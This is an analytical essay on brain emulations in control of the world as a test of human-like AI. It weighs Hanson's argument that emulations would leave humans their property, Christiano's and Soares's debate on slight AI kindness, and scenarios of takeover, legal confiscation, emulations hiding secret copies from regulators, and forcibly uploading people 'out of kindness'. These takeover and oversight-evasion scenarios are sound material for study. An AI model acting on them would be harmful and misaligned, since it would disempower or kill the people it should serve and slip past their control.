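# Brain emulations in control as a test case for human-like AI

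## What a brain emulation is and what giving it control would test

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and philosophers have argued about them for decades, partly because emulations bear on a common hope that an AI with human morality could become far more powerful than humanity and still let humanity live. Emulated people should be the easiest case for that hope, because copying a person's brain would also copy their values, so nobody would have to work out how to give them human ones. The question is what emulated people would do if they thought a thousand times faster than biological humans (people living in ordinary human bodies), could copy themselves at will, and had control. Control here means that they could decide what happens to biological humans, who could not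 stop them.

### How an emulation would be made

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson described the basic method for making an emulation, which Hanson called an "upload". Researchers first pick out units of the brain small enough to have few internal states and few ways of affecting their neighbours. These might be synapses (the junctions between brain cells), whole cells or clusters of cells. For each kind of unit, the researchers learn a rule that gives its next state and the signals it sends, based on its present state and the signals it receives. Then they take one brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. Finally, a computer runs all the rules together. If each rule is good enough, the model gives the same responses to the same inputs as the brain did, though not down to every detail. Hanson thought that good enough rules must exist, because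 physics works locally and brains tolerate small disturbances, but granted that they might be hard to find.

Nothing in the recipe requires anyone to know how a brain composes a sentence or decides to forgive somebody. Hanson compared it with porting software. A programmer who wants an old program on a new machine can write a new version from scratch, which takes an understanding of what the program does. Or the programmer can translate the old one piece by piece, which takes only an understanding of the language it was written in. Emulation is the second kind of job. The person's morality comes across with everything else, without anyone having written it down. (For the same reason, nobody could open the file afterwards and point to it.)

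Laboratories already practise parts of this on animals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues describe the process in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Researchers record neurons firing in a living brain, then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, which destroys the brain. Software traces the neurons through the images and people correct its mistakes, producing a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the neurons' electrical properties. Modellers have to guess these, borrow them or fit them to data. In the crudest fly model Mineault describes, all neurons have identical properties, and each adds up its inputs and fires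 when the total passes a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses times one constant, which the modellers found by trial and error. This model was still enough to reproduce some simple behaviours.

A model can also resemble a person without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it gets a brain's outputs right by reproducing the causes at work inside that brain. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation, and their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none. A simulation of a kind person might likewise be kind only in situations similar to those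 on record, which for almost everyone don't include holding power over the human race.

The "digital twins" of human brains in recent news are simulations in this sense. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The Brighter Side's *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes personal models of 6,986 people, which divide each brain into just 90 regions.

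### Where the technology stands

As of late 2026, the largest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly. It covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons. Laboratories had imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still tracing and checking the neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field. For mice and humans, there were only fragments of about a cubic millimetre. A map is also not enough to produce an emulation. Biologists have had the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* for nearly four decades, but according to a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced model of it can crawl but cannot learn. The chief executive of the startup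 Eon Systems announced this year, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", a claim that *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disputes. Mineault examined later demonstrations in which fly connectomes seemed to play video games, and found that most of those with available code had no full loop from sensation to movement. Size is less of an obstacle than it was. A Japanese supercomputer has run a model of mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. A German one has run a network as large as the human cortex, though Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* makes clear that the network does not copy any particular person's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". The memo estimates that even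 superintelligent AI would need roughly a year, since much of the scanning and testing is slow physical work.

### What a flawed copy does to the premise

An emulation inherits human morality only if it copies the brain accurately enough. Hanson expected most early attempts, which he called "proto-uploads", to go mad or attempt suicide because they would get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong. Emulations that are almost right are more worrying because their flaws would be less obvious.

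*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says a brain model has to capture both how neurons respond from moment to moment and how their connections change over hours and days as the brain learns. The moment-to-moment responses seem robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Learning seems delicate. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a single amino acid difference in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably still be coherent. The memo compares it to a person on a drug for a very long time, "recognizably similar but with altered learning, emotional regulation, and personality". It might also drift into states that no biological brain can enter.

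Errors there would matter because much of what stops people from hurting each other is plausibly emotional, and comes from pity and guilt more than from principle. An emulation that felt slightly less pity than its original could still remember every promise the original had made and answer questions about ethics correctly, and the family might not notice the difference. Errors in the learning rules would also build up with experience, and a fast emulation would gain a lot of experience quickly.

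Such errors are hard to check for. Zanichelli and colleagues want emulations tested against brain activity that the modellers had not used, behaviour in a body, and responses to deliberate interference. They report that the field has no standard criteria for any of these tests. Jeffrey Brown, a researcher interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, sees no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

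If a flawed emulation took over and killed everyone, that would show that copying brains is difficult. It would be weak evidence about human morality, because the emulation would have had only an approximation of it. Such an emulation is better thought of as a human-like AI of unknown quality. We can learn about human morality only by assuming that the copy is faithful, and in practice somebody would have to verify that.

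### Speed, copies and saved states

Even a perfect emulation would be in a different position from its original, because being software changes what it can do and what others can do to it.

The speed-up of an emulation is how many times faster than a biological brain it runs. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation lives through 1,000 years of subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) in one calendar year. If it asks a biological human a question and the reply takes one minute, the emulation waits 1,000 subjective minutes, or almost 17 hours. For the emulation, talking with a human would be more like exchanging letters than having an ordinary conversation.

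A population of very fast emulations would not be possible at first, because it would require computing to be far cheaper or far more plentiful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one human brain at ordinary speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips used for AI, mostly to hold the state of all the synapses in memory. At its central estimate of 20,000 chips, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations at that speed.

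Copying is simpler. If a machine can read out an emulation's state and write it into a second machine, there are then two minds, which start out identical and diverge from that moment. A copy family is all the emulations that descend in this way from one original person. The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that scanning would probably cost much more than copying, so a thousand emulations of one person would be cheaper than one emulation each of a thousand people. Hanson stresses that copies need no childhood or schooling. Their numbers could grow as fast as factories produced hardware and somebody paid for it.

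A saved state is a stored snapshot from which fresh copies can start. It serves as a backup, so an emulation whose hardware burns down loses only the time since the last save. It also lets an employer, or the emulation itself, pick a moment when the emulation is trained, rested and cooperative, and start from there repeatedly. Access to the saved state also permits editing. Early editing would probably be clumsy, because builders can emulate a brain by understanding its units without understanding its thoughts. They could turn a chemical signal up or down throughout the brain, much as a drug does, long before they could find and rewrite one belief. But they could try each change on a copy and go back to the snapshot if they disliked the result.

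An emulation can do all of this, and others can also do it to an emulation. Hanson worried that if thieves stole a single copy of someone, that person might end up as millions of tortured slaves. An emulation running on someone else's hardware controls very little, so the relevant case here is emulations that also control the machines they run on.

### The test

The thought experiment goes like this.

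1. Take a person of ordinary decency and suppose that the emulation is faithful. It reacts to suffering, promises and strangers as that person does.
2. Leave the psychology alone and change the situation. Add the speed, the copies, the saved states and control over biological humans.
3. Let this run long enough to matter to biological humans. A single calendar decade at a speed-up of 1,000 is 10,000 subjective years.
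4. See whether biological humans are still alive.

If humans died with brain emulations in control, the cause could not be that engineers had written down the wrong values, which is the usual worry about AI, because the emulations would have had human morality from the start. That would show that human morality alone is not enough in this situation, and that an AI successfully given human values would still need something further, perhaps a limit on its power. If humans survived, the result would be harder to apply to AI, which could have human-like values without a human brain.

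"Leave the psychology alone" must still allow the emulation to change its mind, as people do. An emulation that cares less about biological humans after a thousand subjective years has undergone value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about. If humans die as a result, the test has still failed, because the tendency to drift came from the original brain. Damage from a bad scan is different because the original brain never had it.

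The choice of person matters too. The first step requires someone decent because an emulated tyrant who behaves tyrannically teaches us nothing. But in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) warn that a straight copy of a human brain would have its strengths but also its weaknesses, including a preference for those close to us, and that even choosing an exemplary mind such as Gandhi's would not solve this problem. That preference could matter a lot for emulations, because after a few subjective centuries among their own kind, they might no longer feel closest to biological humans.

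### Who holds control, and what humans keep

So far "emulations in control" has covered three different arrangements. One emulated person might hold control, and the outcome would then depend on that person's character and how it changes with age. A copy family, made up of copies of one person, might hold it instead. The copies would share that person's blind spots, so a second copy would be a poor check on the first, although Hanson thought that some families would be loyal and others would quarrel constantly. Or control might belong to a whole society of emulations, drawn from many originals, with laws, markets and factions. In a society, biological humans could fare badly or well without anybody having decided on it.

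"Preserving humans" is just as vague. In the strict sense, it means that biological humans stay alive. Keeping their property and keeping political power are separate, further conditions. A foreigner can own a house in a country where she can't vote, and a prisoner may be alive with neither property nor a vote. If control means that biological humans cannot stop the emulations, then humans keep any remaining property or votes only as long as the emulations allow it.

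Three possible holders of control and three outcomes make nine questions, and people who seem to disagree about emulations are often answering different ones. Hanson writes about a society of emulations, and much of his 1994 case is about wealth. He argues that everyone could do better by accepting emulations than by trying to delay or segregate them. The researcher Carl Shulman writes about groups of related copies whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. Someone could consistently believe that a large society of emulations would leave biological humans alive and still refuse to let any single emulated person make the decision.

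Whether emulations are conscious affects how good the outcome would be, but not what they would do. A faithful emulation acts as its original would, so, as Hanson observes, it acts as if it feels, whether or not it does. (Beliefs about its feelings could well affect how emulations and biological humans treat each other.) Kent points out that a working emulation need not be conscious, and that emulations without consciousness would presumably have no ethical weight. In that case, a future in which billions of emulations had replaced biological humans would contain nobody whose life mattered. If the emulations are conscious, the same future would contain billions of people, though the end of biological humans would still be terrible for those humans.

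## Hanson's argument that emulations would treat humans like retirees

Hanson's argument for expecting biological humans to survive starts with wages and depends very little on the emulations' morality. He sketched it in *If Uploads Come First* and expanded it in *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) into a detailed forecast of an emulation society. In both versions, biological humans lose their jobs and then live on what they own. The safety argument explains why the emulations would let them keep their property.

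### How copying puts biological humans out of work

Suppose an emulation works as a contract lawyer, which is the 1994 essay's example, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch. If she doesn't mind having another of herself around, she will agree as long as she thinks the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy doesn't need a benefactor, because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. But each copy adds another contract lawyer to the market, which lowers wages for all of them. She and any like-minded rivals will keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest that any of them would accept for a copy.

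Only a few emulations in each trade would need to be willing to copy themselves. Most might hate the idea, but they would still have to compete with the copies. Hanson expected a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of the same person. Copies would take longer to enter trades that no emulation had learned, but they could also borrow money to pay for their training.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson divided an emulation's wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running its hardware, the cost of training one worker divided by the number of copies, and whatever extra it takes to get a second productive emulation to compete for the job. If training a surgeon costs a million dollars and there are a million copies, each copy has to earn back one dollar. Hanson thought almost all wages would fall to within about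 a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once laboratories had scanned about a thousand people and found about a thousand useful tweaks to their minds.

No biological human could live on that, and changing jobs wouldn't help. Ordinary machines have left people with work because they are so unlike people that people remain better at something. Emulations are so similar to people that if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them, as Hanson told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. His conclusion there was that "all humans must retire", and quickly. (Some would have a little longer. Early emulations would lack good bodies, so the 1994 essay has janitors keeping their jobs for longer than programmers.)

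Total output, meanwhile, would soar, because factories could make workers as fast as other equipment. In the book's introduction, Hanson predicts that the economy would double roughly every month, compared with every 15 years now. He bases this partly on history. The forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farmer population about every 1,000, so each new era multiplied the growth rate by between 64 and 256. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson admits that these are "fantastic predictions" from only a few data points. He also argues from engineering. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes his estimate that machine shops and factories can already make their own mass in similar machines in one to three months.

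The typical emulation in this economy runs about 1,000 times faster than a human brain, an estimate Hanson expects to be right to within a factor of four. The era lasts a year or two of calendar time, or a thousand years or more for a typical emulation, and then something else replaces it.

All of this assumes that emulations arrive before other kinds of AI can do human work. Hanson told io9 that AI would need two to four centuries at its recent pace. AI has since progressed far faster, so emulations may always have to compete with other AI for work. This weakens the wage forecast more than the safety argument, which requires only a society of emulations who own property and want to keep it.

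### Who gets rich and who starves

Hanson points out that biological humans would start out owning everything the emulation economy grew from, including the land, shares and patents. They could also own the loans that paid for the copies. In his 1994 essay, he argues that if people held roughly the same mix of assets, most would gain more as owners than they lost as workers, so they could stop working and still get richer.

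That "if" is important. Suppose two neighbours each spend $2,000 a month and both lose their jobs. One has no savings and can't pay for the first month. The other has $10,000 in a fund that tracks an economy doubling monthly. She withdraws $2,000 at the start of each month, and the rest doubles by the end of it. She has $16,000 after one month, $100,000 after four and about $24.6 million after a year.

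The saver needed only $4,000, or two months' expenses, to break even. With exactly that, she would withdraw half each month and the other half would double back to $4,000. With $3,000, she would run out of money after two months.

The calculation also assumes that her living costs stay constant. If they doubled every month along with the economy, her $10,000 would last five months. Emulations don't eat, but they need electricity, metal and space, and Hanson lists land rents among the outside changes that would do most to alter human lives. He expects emulations to crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, which would help protect her from rising costs, but he told MIT IDE that this would hold "at least for a while".

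If the neighbour dies, it will be because he can't sell anything for enough to buy food, not because anyone attacked him or stole from him. Hanson foresaw this in 1994 and advised people to spread their wealth across many assets or, if they had none, to find ways of selling a share of their future wages in advance. He also thought that many people wouldn't bother and would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In the io9 interview, he said that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that charity from emulations might focus on offering them a chance to become emulations. That might well save the neighbour, depending on one's view of personal identity, but there would be one fewer biological human. Hanson's safety argument therefore covers people like the saver, but a great many people without assets could die even if everybody honours every contract.

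### Why the emulations would not rob her

By the end of the year, the saver is rich, idle and very slow, and she could not defend her fortune against anyone. Hanson bases his argument on her resemblance to a retiree. Workers today could kill all the retirees and take their property. He says they don't, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political system they rely on, and partly because they have many direct ties to retirees. He hopes emulations would leave biological humans alone for the same reasons.

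Hanson's 1994 essay makes an earlier version of the argument with a different comparison. To the worry that emulations might refuse to repay their loans and seize everything by force, Hanson replies that short people could likewise revolt tonight and kill all the tall people. Many groups could take over if their members could coordinate, but they rarely try. Short people have tall friends, and they know that if they kill the tall tonight, blond people might be next, and then anyone.

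Hanson explained the mechanism in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a 2009 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that organising a majority to rob or exterminate a minority takes a lot of effort, so the minority must have enough to make it worthwhile. Doing it once makes it easier to do again, so members of the majority also have to weigh the increased danger to themselves. A minority that is mixed into the rest of society is harder to target, because its members hear about the plan early, they can retaliate or suggest another victim, and their deaths would disrupt the lives of people who depend on them or love them.

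Very little of this requires emulations to be kind. Ties of affection help, but emulations would respect human property mainly out of self-interest, because each wants its own property to be safe and fears a world in which the strong make a habit of taking. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that in the long run a shared law matters more than agreement on the right values. He compared this to choosing a country to retire to, in a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Overcoming Bias : Prefer Law To Values*. A pensioner moving abroad needs the locals to respect property, not to love her, and she is safest if the law that protects her is the one they use among themselves.

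Emulations would be unusually good at this kind of peace. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* says that strangers need only be similar enough to us to use trade, contracts, law and treaties, and a faithful copy of a human brain plainly is. What emulations inherit from humans therefore matters to Hanson's argument, but the useful part is prudence. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies that a powerful AI that wanted good things for us would be far better than one that merely traded with us. That is true, and Hanson's argument is most useful as a second line of defence in case the AI stops wanting good things for us.

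### Could a law single out biological humans?

Hanson's argument works well for ordinary crime. If an emulation empties the saver's account, other emulations have reason to want the thief in prison, because a thief who practises on humans can go on to steal from emulations. The courts and police already exist, so extending their protection to a few slow human account holders takes little extra work.

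Confiscation by law is harder to rule out, because the emulations' own government might be able to write a rule that takes from biological humans and frightens nobody else. A rule against tall people would frighten almost everybody, since height comes in degrees and the next rule could use hair colour. But whether someone has a biological body is usually a yes-or-no matter, and people change only from biological to emulated. Hanson concedes that workers today expect to retire, while emulations don't expect to become human. A law confiscating the property of everyone with a biological body would never apply to an emulation.

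Hanson answers that emulations would have retirees too. Minds grow inflexible with experience, so he expects an emulation to have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, then retire to a slower, cheaper speed and live on savings. At a speed-up of 1,000, that career takes about five weeks of ordinary time. Working emulations would therefore see many slow, idle, vulnerable owners of their own kind, and could expect to join them soon. Slate Star Codex compares these retirees to today's organised pensioners, who have political power out of proportion to their numbers, and suggests that emulation retirees would use such power to protect slow rich people in general.

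How much this protects humans depends on how emulations see the confiscation. Every emulation with savings should be alarmed if they see it as taking from people who are idle and can't fight back, but retired emulations might support it if they see it as taking from people with the wrong kind of body. Lawmakers would have good reason to present it the second way. Hanson also expects most emulations alive at any moment to be copies that last only a few hours. Personal retirement can't mean much to them, though it might mean a lot to the copy family that holds the savings.

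Hanson's own forecast weakens some of the other obstacles. Short people have trouble coordinating because there are billions of them. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the thousand most productive copy families, who know each other very well and whose representatives could all meet in one lecture hall. But the smallest of these families would have good reason to worry about being the next target.

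The argument's greater weakness is that emulations and humans may not stay integrated. Hanson warned in the 1994 essay that violence is more common between groups that live apart, as in wars between neighbouring nations and rebellions by ethnic minorities or slaves. Hanson therefore advised letting emulations live and work among ordinary people and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions, and advised against banishing them to space or the seas or treating them as property. But in the 2016 forecast, the two groups separate without anyone being banished. Emulation cities may be too hot or toxic for biological humans to enter, and the speed difference makes conversation tedious. Hanson expects emulations to see humans and human habits as low-status, and writes in a summary of the book that they would feel gratitude towards humans but not respect. Most emulations would also be copies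 of about a thousand people, so their family ties to humans would lead back to only about a thousand families.

The emulations' speed would also deprive humans of early warning. If emulations spent a subjective year debating whether to rob biological humans, less than nine hours of calendar time would pass. Someone who went to bed when the debate started could miss nearly all of it. She would have to trust emulated lawyers and lobbyists to speak for her.

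Humans and emulations could still be integrated through property and law, by holding shares in the same funds and suing in the same courts. The book recommends mixing the two groups' institutions, which seems right because shared institutions can work between people who never meet. They could make confiscation considerably harder, but not impossible, because a government could use share registers to tell human owners from emulations.

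How much emulations would gain by robbing humans changes over time, in a way that mostly supports Hanson's argument. They would gain the most at the start, when biological humans own nearly everything, but at that point the emulations are few and still remember human lives and families. Later, the human share of wealth falls, even as total human wealth rises. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* suggests that human holdings might become so small by comparison that emulations wouldn't bother to buy them up. Land is the exception, since nobody can make more of it. Reason quotes Hanson as expecting that the economies descended from this one could fill the Earth within a few decades of calendar time.

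Hanson's argument relies on incentives, and people sometimes act against their own interests. A commenter under the 2009 post objected that attempts at extermination have been common in the last two centuries, and the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that fast human-like minds would probably turn on humans. Copying might also fill the population with emulations that don't share the values of the people who first agreed to the laws.

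### Losing a fortune legally

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an opinion piece on *The Age of Em*, calls the book too optimistic on this point. It argues that very clever emulations "should figure out a way to take all the income" from biological humans, who would then go extinct unless the emulations gave them some kind of welfare. It doesn't say how the emulations would do this. If they would use theft or confiscation, the arguments above apply. But there are also legal ways to take money from slower thinkers, and Hanson's comparison with retirees is a weaker reply to those, because many real retirees lose their savings to people who never break a law.

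Fees show how this could happen. Suppose the saver's fund charges an ordinary-sounding 1% a year, but the managers are emulations and the contract counts subjective years. At a speed-up of 1,000, they collect the fee a thousand times in one calendar year. The economy grows 4,096-fold in that time, but the fees still reduce an untouched $10,000 to about $1,770.

A decent reply is that a 1% fee would ruin emulated investors too, because an economy that doubles monthly grows by only about 0.8% per subjective year. They would notice and move their money to a cheaper fund. If the saver can join that fund on the same terms, their vigilance protects her as well, so she doesn't have to outwit them. She would still be in danger from products that only biological humans buy, because no fast and careful customer would be checking the terms.

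### Who would pay for the neighbour?

The neighbour with no savings needs a transfer from someone, and Hanson and Hughes (2007) debated such transfers in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". He wanted a guaranteed basic income, limits on copying, and regulation to slow the transition, and he asked Hanson to consider the future from the position of the billions who live on a few dollars a day. Hanson protested that he was forecasting and had not ruled out redistribution, and he asked who would pay whom.

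Once wages have collapsed, the typical emulation has far less money than the typical biological human, so a tax on emulations to support humans would take from the poor to give to the relatively rich, at least if every copy counts as a person. Biological humans also cost far more to support. At Hanson's illustrative cost of a dollar a year per emulation, the neighbour's $24,000 a year would keep 24,000 emulations running. Both men, though on opposite sides of a debate about fairness, thought that people who could upload but refused would have a weaker claim to help, so it seems unwise for the neighbour to count on emulations to vote for that help.

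Hughes also wanted laws to keep emulations' wages up, and Hanson gave an example of what that would involve. Suppose the legal minimum wage is $100 a year and running an emulation costs $1. An emulation called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him a million dollars a year. He could instead secretly make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. The copies wouldn't report him, because they are him. To stop this, a government might have to inspect every computer able to run an emulation efficiently, and other countries would have to do the same. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance.

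A law against robbing biological humans would be easier to enforce, since the victims would complain. But a welfare system for them would have John Smith's problem, because the emulations it taxed could hide or move. Hanson expected the emulation economy to flourish in the few places with the friendliest rules, which would soon dominate the world. In his 1994 essay, he says that if politicians have to do something for the losers, they should tax emulations rather than ban them, but he also warns that especially heavy taxes on emulations might provoke the revolt that integration is supposed to prevent. Raising taxes to support humans without savings could therefore endanger the humans who did save.

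### How much Hanson promises

Hanson doesn't claim that any of this makes biological humans safe. *The Age of Em* says that it mostly ignores them, and Hanson says their fate is harder to predict than that of typical emulations because they are on the edge of the society he describes. He calls their peaceful retirement "a reasonable hope". The 2009 post also sets conditions: the newcomers must stay well integrated, gain power gradually and peacefully, and respect existing law at every step. Gradual change may be the hardest condition to meet. Hanson told MIT IDE that the revolution could happen within five years of emulations appearing, which is gradual enough for someone living a thousand times faster but leaves biological humans very little time to write new laws.

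The hope also covers only the era of emulations, which lasts a year or two, so a test that runs for a calendar decade would still have at least eight years to go when the era ended. Slate Star Codex lists an apocalypse and a superintelligent AI among the things that might end the era. Hanson describes what follows as "I know not what", and adds that both biological humans and retired emulations would care greatly about what it was.

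## The argument that a little human concern would be enough

Hanson argues that emulations would have selfish reasons to leave biological humans alone, but those reasons could stop applying. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed another reason for hope, which he developed for AI in general. Keeping humans alive would use almost none of a very powerful civilisation's resources, so the civilisation might do it even if it cared about humans only slightly. People disagree about whether an AI would care at all, but a faithful emulation of a decent person would, so the argument applies most clearly to emulations.

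### How little concern it takes

Christiano set out the argument in an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* reproduces. He used "kindness" to mean caring whether weak beings that already exist get what they want, even if they have no power to bargain. He measured it by the share of its resources that a mind would spend on giving them what they want. Humans have some of this kindness. Christiano argued that we kill cows when it helps us get something else, but not for arbitrarily trivial reasons. He thought humanity would collectively spend well over a millionth of its resources on what weaker beings want.

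The price of sparing humanity could be much lower than that. Commenting on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us*, Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by only a billionth to a trillionth by killing everyone. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year, and people already spend more than that on treating fictional characters well. (Christiano isn't especially optimistic, though. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.)

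Even if sparing humans would take only a small share of an AI's resources, the AI would have to want to spare them. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the billionaire Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, won't send you $77, although that is about the same share of his wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Arnault could easily afford it but doesn't especially want to. Yudkowsky and Christiano could agree completely on how many resources sparing humans would take and still disagree about whether humans would survive, because they disagree about whether an AI would want to spare them.

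As Christiano summarises Yudkowsky's view, human kindness came from a series of accidents. Our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of who owed what, and used empathy to predict each other. On this view, there is no reason to expect an AI built differently to develop the same kindness. Christiano replied that if ten unrelated accidents all made humans kinder, other minds probably had their own accidents that made them kinder too. He found one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. Training could therefore remove an AI's kindness if kindness were a handicap.

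None of this has to be settled for emulations, because the copied brain already contains the result of the accidents and nobody needs to recreate them. *Niceness is unnatural*, another essay by Soares, discusses the idea that real caring benefits humans because people can detect those who only pretend to care. Emulations in control wouldn't need biological humans to trust them, so the worry is that caring about humans would no longer benefit them. Inheritance helps here too, because feelings can outlast the rewards that produced them, as when people visit grandparents who have nothing left to give them.

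A decent person's emulation would also start with much more than Christiano's minimum. Most people don't decide whether to kill someone by weighing the gains against the losses. Arnault may refuse to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he would kill the stranger for $77.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If emulations spread through the solar system and surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose only that fraction of their energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. If they devoted even a millionth of their resources to weaker beings, that would cover this loss more than 2,000 times over. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* suggests that even if they took the Sun apart, artificial light could replace sunlight on Earth using less than a billionth of the Sun's normal output.

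The larger loss may come from delay. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of everything it could eventually reach.

Emulations would give up far more by sparing Earth while they are still confined to it. Suppose, for illustration, that their energy use starts at humanity's present 20 terawatts and doubles every month, like Hanson's economy. Suppose also that they don't become more efficient and that no shortage of materials or machinery slows them down. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, which is 8,700 times what humanity uses now. The emulations' energy use would match that after about 13 doublings, or 13 months. It would take another 31 months to match the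 output of the whole Sun.

These assumptions are extreme. If energy use doubled every year, the emulations would take 13 years to match Earth's sunlight, and at 2% growth a year they would take about 450. But at any steady rate of growth, most of the increase comes in the last few doublings. Three doublings before matching the sunlight, the emulations would use only an eighth as much energy as it provides, and Earth might still seem to have plenty of room.

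Heat could become dangerous sooner. If the emulations ran on nuclear power instead of sunlight, nearly all the energy they used would end up as extra heat. In the monthly case, after a little over nine months they would be producing a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by 6°C or more once temperatures settled.

How much energy the emulations would have to give up depends on what they try to save. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone, as Yudkowsky notes. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth. Growing everyone's food would take 80 terawatts, or about one part in 2,000, if crops turn 1% of the sunlight that falls on them into food. So even in month 13, emulations could keep everyone alive in shelters with a very small share of their energy. If they also wanted to leave the fields, forests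 and weather alone, they would have to give up nearly all the sunlight. Redwood Research warns that a slightly caring AI might keep humans alive in a shelter while it boils the oceans.

Someone who would devote exactly a millionth of their resources to weaker beings would therefore spare the whole Earth once emulations had the solar system, but wouldn't give enough to feed humanity while emulations had only Earth. This doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks people would devote much more than a millionth. But biological humans would first have to survive the period when emulations had only Earth and keeping humans alive took a larger share of their resources.

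Emulations might also find delay harder to bear than other AIs would. Redwood Research lists impatience among the reasons that slight concern might not be enough, and a one-month delay is 83 subjective years at a speed-up of 1,000. Suppose an emulation values a reward 3% less for each subjective year it has to wait, which is a fairly ordinary rate for a person. A reward that arrived a calendar month late would then be worth about 8% of its full value to the emulation. The emulation would lose nearly everything from a delay that would lose a patient AI less than a billionth. It might still refuse to kill anyone to save time, but humans would then be protected by that refusal rather than by how small a sacrifice it takes to spare them.

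### Kind acts that leave nobody alive

Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing humans' wishes in precisely the right way, those humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would find that way. It might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people survived what they asked for. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Or it might lead people through a series of changes, each of which they approved, until they became something they would never have agreed to become.

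This objection is much weaker against emulated people. Someone who has been a child, and perhaps raised one, knows that babies should grow up and that people on bad nights say things they don't mean. Christiano's reply to Soares was about ordinary people, most of whom, he said, would try a different plan if the creatures they wanted to help hated the first one. He made an exception for some utilitarians, who might do what they thought best without asking. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to alter humans instead of killing them, though he wasn't sure what he would eventually conclude.

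Soares had another objection, which is about human kindness itself, so copying a human brain doesn't answer it. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures who understood friendship. He guessed that if people met a young alien species, they would try to improve it. People who care about weaker beings often have opinions about what those beings should become. And nobody spends even a small sum on one thing if the same money could buy something they like better.

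For emulations, the obvious candidate for the better thing would be to turn everyone into emulations. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but that keeping humans only as emulations might take much less, perhaps a trillionth. An emulated person might sincerely recommend it, because she remembers a body that ached and aged, and now she has backups. If she scanned a dying man against his will, she could believe that she had saved his life, and if the scan was good, the resulting emulation would remember being him and perhaps thank her. But scanning would destroy the brain, as today's methods do, so scanning everyone would leave no biological humans.

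Soares observed that most people he meets don't believe an upload would be them, and would call uploading death. Redwood Research counts scanning without consent as death unless the person would accept it after thinking it over. An emulation that respected refusals would leave the unwilling alone, as many decent people would. But one that was sure it knew better might see those refusals as a fear that people get over once they have been scanned. An emulation is probably more likely than any other mind to kill people out of kindness in this way.

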